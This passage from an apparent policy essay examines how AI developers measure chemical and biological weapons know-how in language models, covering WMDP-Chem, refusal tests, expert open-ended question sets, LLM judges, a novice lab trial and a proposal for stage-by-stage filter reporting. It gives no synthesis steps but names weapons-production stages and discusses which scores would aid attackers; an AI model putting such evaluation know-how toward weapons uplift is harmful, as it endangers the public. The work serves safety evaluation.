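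Refusals complicate the comparison because a refusal marked as a wrong answer looks the same as missing knowledge. Meta drops refusals and occasional errors before calculating its scores, which avoids this mistake but may exclude the most sensitive questions. In the tests of CWM and three other models, gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions, or about seven. Seven refusals hardly affect the total, but if all seven were about purification, they would make up more than a third of the questions in that category.

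WMDP is also public, so its questions may end up in training data and raise a model's score. Or a developer may delete pages that contain the questions, which would lower the score without removing much know-how. This is another reason for developers to keep some questions private.

### How developers test for chemical weapons knowledge

Meta publishes six scores for chemical and biological capability, and only WMDP-Chem is specific to chemistry. The others cover molecular biology, virology, human pathogens, the WMDP biology questions and finding errors in biology protocols. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards was "high risk" for chemical or biological weapons, but most of the published capability evidence for that judgement is biological.

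Meta does organize another chemistry test roughly by stage. This internal refusal test contains requests about development, procurement, production, device integration, security and avoiding regulators. Muse Spark Contemplating refused 99.8% of them, compared with 88.4% for GPT-5.4 and 97.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta publishes only the total, so readers can't tell whether the 0.2% that Muse Spark didn't refuse was spread evenly across the stages.

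A refusal test measures how often a model declines to help, which doesn't show whether it could. A model with extensive know-how and good safeguards may refuse nearly every question, while a filtered model with no safeguards may attempt them all and get most wrong. To test whether the targeted know-how has been removed, a developer therefore has to turn the safeguards off first, or at least count refusals separately.

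Amazon combines multiple-choice tests with studies of how much a model helps people. It also uses a chemistry test in which the model has to recognize chemicals from drawings of their structures, assess the hazards and judge what response is appropriate. On this test, Nova 2.0 Lite scored between the two earlier models, although it had beaten both on WMDP-Chem. The gap on WMDP-Chem was only five points, so chance could explain the change in ranking, but the two tests may also measure different parts of chemistry.

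The importance of the choice of test is clearer in biology. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a model called Beam with 12 others. Beam came first on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, eighth on general molecular biology, and eleventh on each of two tasks that required several steps with software tools. The exact ranks mean little, because the top five models on the pathogen test were within one point of each other and the two software tasks had only ten cases each. Still, the pathogen score alone would have given readers the wrong impression of how well Beam carries out a long task.

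### Answers without options

A model can guess the answer to a four-option question, but examiners can make guessing harder while keeping fixed answers. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. A model that marked each statement at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of getting credit with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

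Open-ended questions are a stronger test because the model has to produce the answer itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions and a similar set in biology. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and interpreting the output of scientific software. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology ones. By 2025 the best models exceeded the experts' biology score by about 60%, and the institute described their chemistry results as "quickly catching up".

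Some of the institute's questions test troubleshooting, where the model has to suggest why an experiment went wrong. Experts scored 38% in chemistry and 44% in biology. The institute found that every leading model it tested could beat the experts at troubleshooting, and that in biology the best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%.

Troubleshooting questions test know-how more directly than questions about chemical properties do. Someone who has only memorized a procedure may not know what to do when it fails, and fixing failures is a large part of an experienced chemist's work. If a filter removes know-how, troubleshooting scores should therefore fall. If the model does worse on factual questions but troubleshoots as well as before, the filter has probably removed the wrong texts.

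Open-ended answers are harder to mark. The institute uses other language models as judges and says that checking their quality is still a significant part of its work. Small errors matter most when a model knows very little. Suppose a filtered model answers 5% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct answers but also 10% of the wrong ones. The measured score is:

0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 14%

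The model's measured know-how would be almost three times the actual amount, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. Chemists would find the error by checking a sample of the judge's decisions.

The institute sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell how many of the chemistry questions concern synthesis, purification or any other stage. Like WMDP-Chem, the set gives a total score, though its questions are harder.

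### When novices use the knowledge

All of these tests measure what a model can write, not whether a person can use it in a laboratory. The best evidence on that question comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, without instructions from the staff, on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus.

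The researchers mainly measured how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the language model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The models ran without safety classifiers, and the researchers had chosen them partly for their high scores on biology tests, so neither blocked answers nor weak models can easily explain the result.

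Language models may still have helped in the trial. In the group that had them, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

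So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with model access to succeed, so they overestimated both how easy the work was and how much the models would help.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between test scores and practice. Experts write test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of those who had one never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

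Other studies have found larger effects on written work. The AI Security Institute reports that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. It also says that novices with a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between more use and better results in the cell-growing task and didn't find one. The institute gives no figures for its laboratory finding, so it is hard to say whether the results conflict.

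The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and participants got the newest ones only in its final weeks. Later models score higher on the same kind of test. SecureBio, which helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, found that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% on it, above every human expert who had taken it. The trial therefore doesn't measure how much a novice would gain from a model in late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

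The 2025 result doesn't automatically apply to chemistry. Danzig's view that trained people can make a chemical agent by following a recipe suggests that written know-how may be more useful in chemistry than in biology, though the novices in this trial were not trained. The trial does show why a developer shouldn't treat points on a test as units of risk. A filter that lowers a purification score by 30 points might barely affect a novice who would have failed anyway, but greatly hinder a trained chemist who was missing one piece of information.

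### A proposal for reporting by stage

Developers could learn much more about a removal target from a report with separate scores for each stage. The design proposed here would cover all seven stages, including stabilization and scale-up. For each stage, a model would answer questions about listed substances, unlisted substances that behave similarly, and harmless chemistry that needs the same kind of reasoning. An unfiltered model should score about the same on all three sets, and if it doesn't, the questions are badly matched.

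With invented scores, the results for one stage might look like this:

| Model | Listed substances | Unlisted substances | Harmless chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Filtered by name | 45% | 78% | 79% |
| Filtered by know-how | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Filtered too broadly | 35% | 36% | 40% |

The name filter removed what the model knew about the substances on the list and left the technique almost intact. The know-how filter lowered both hazardous scores at a modest cost to ordinary chemistry. The broad filter has the lowest hazardous scores of the three, so a report with only one total would rank it first, although it ruined the model for chemists. A simple subtraction makes the difference clear:

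selective loss = fall on hazardous questions − fall on harmless questions

For unlisted substances, the selective loss is 1 point with the name filter, 33 with the know-how filter and 4 with the broad one.

The main obstacle is the number of questions. Seven stages with three sets each make 21 scores. A 95% margin of 10 points takes about 96 questions per score, or roughly 2,000 in total, and a margin of 5 points takes about 8,000 in total. WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 3,668 questions, or at least $55 each. At that rate, 2,000 questions would cost at least $110,000 and 8,000 would cost about $440,000. Open-ended questions would probably cost more. About one of the 21 scores would also fall outside its margin by chance, so a surprising result for a single stage would need a second test.

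McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write STREAM, a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological tests in their model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with that standard and finds that all of them were weaker on giving examples of test material and listing test conditions. A stage-by-stage report should state those conditions in full, including whether the model could search the web, how many attempts it had and how the examiners counted refusals.

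Example questions are harder to publish, because readers may learn something from a good question about weapons know-how even without its answer. A body that can protect the real questions, such as a government laboratory, should keep them, run the tests and release the scores. Developers could illustrate the format with a fictitious substance such as tarvolene and publish a small sample of the harmless questions. Publishing all of them would be unwise, since together they might reveal which ordinary techniques the examiners consider relevant to weapons.

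A public table of absolute scores by stage would help an attacker choose which model to consult about each problem. It would be safer to publish how much each score fell after filtering and give the absolute scores only to regulators and vetted reviewers.
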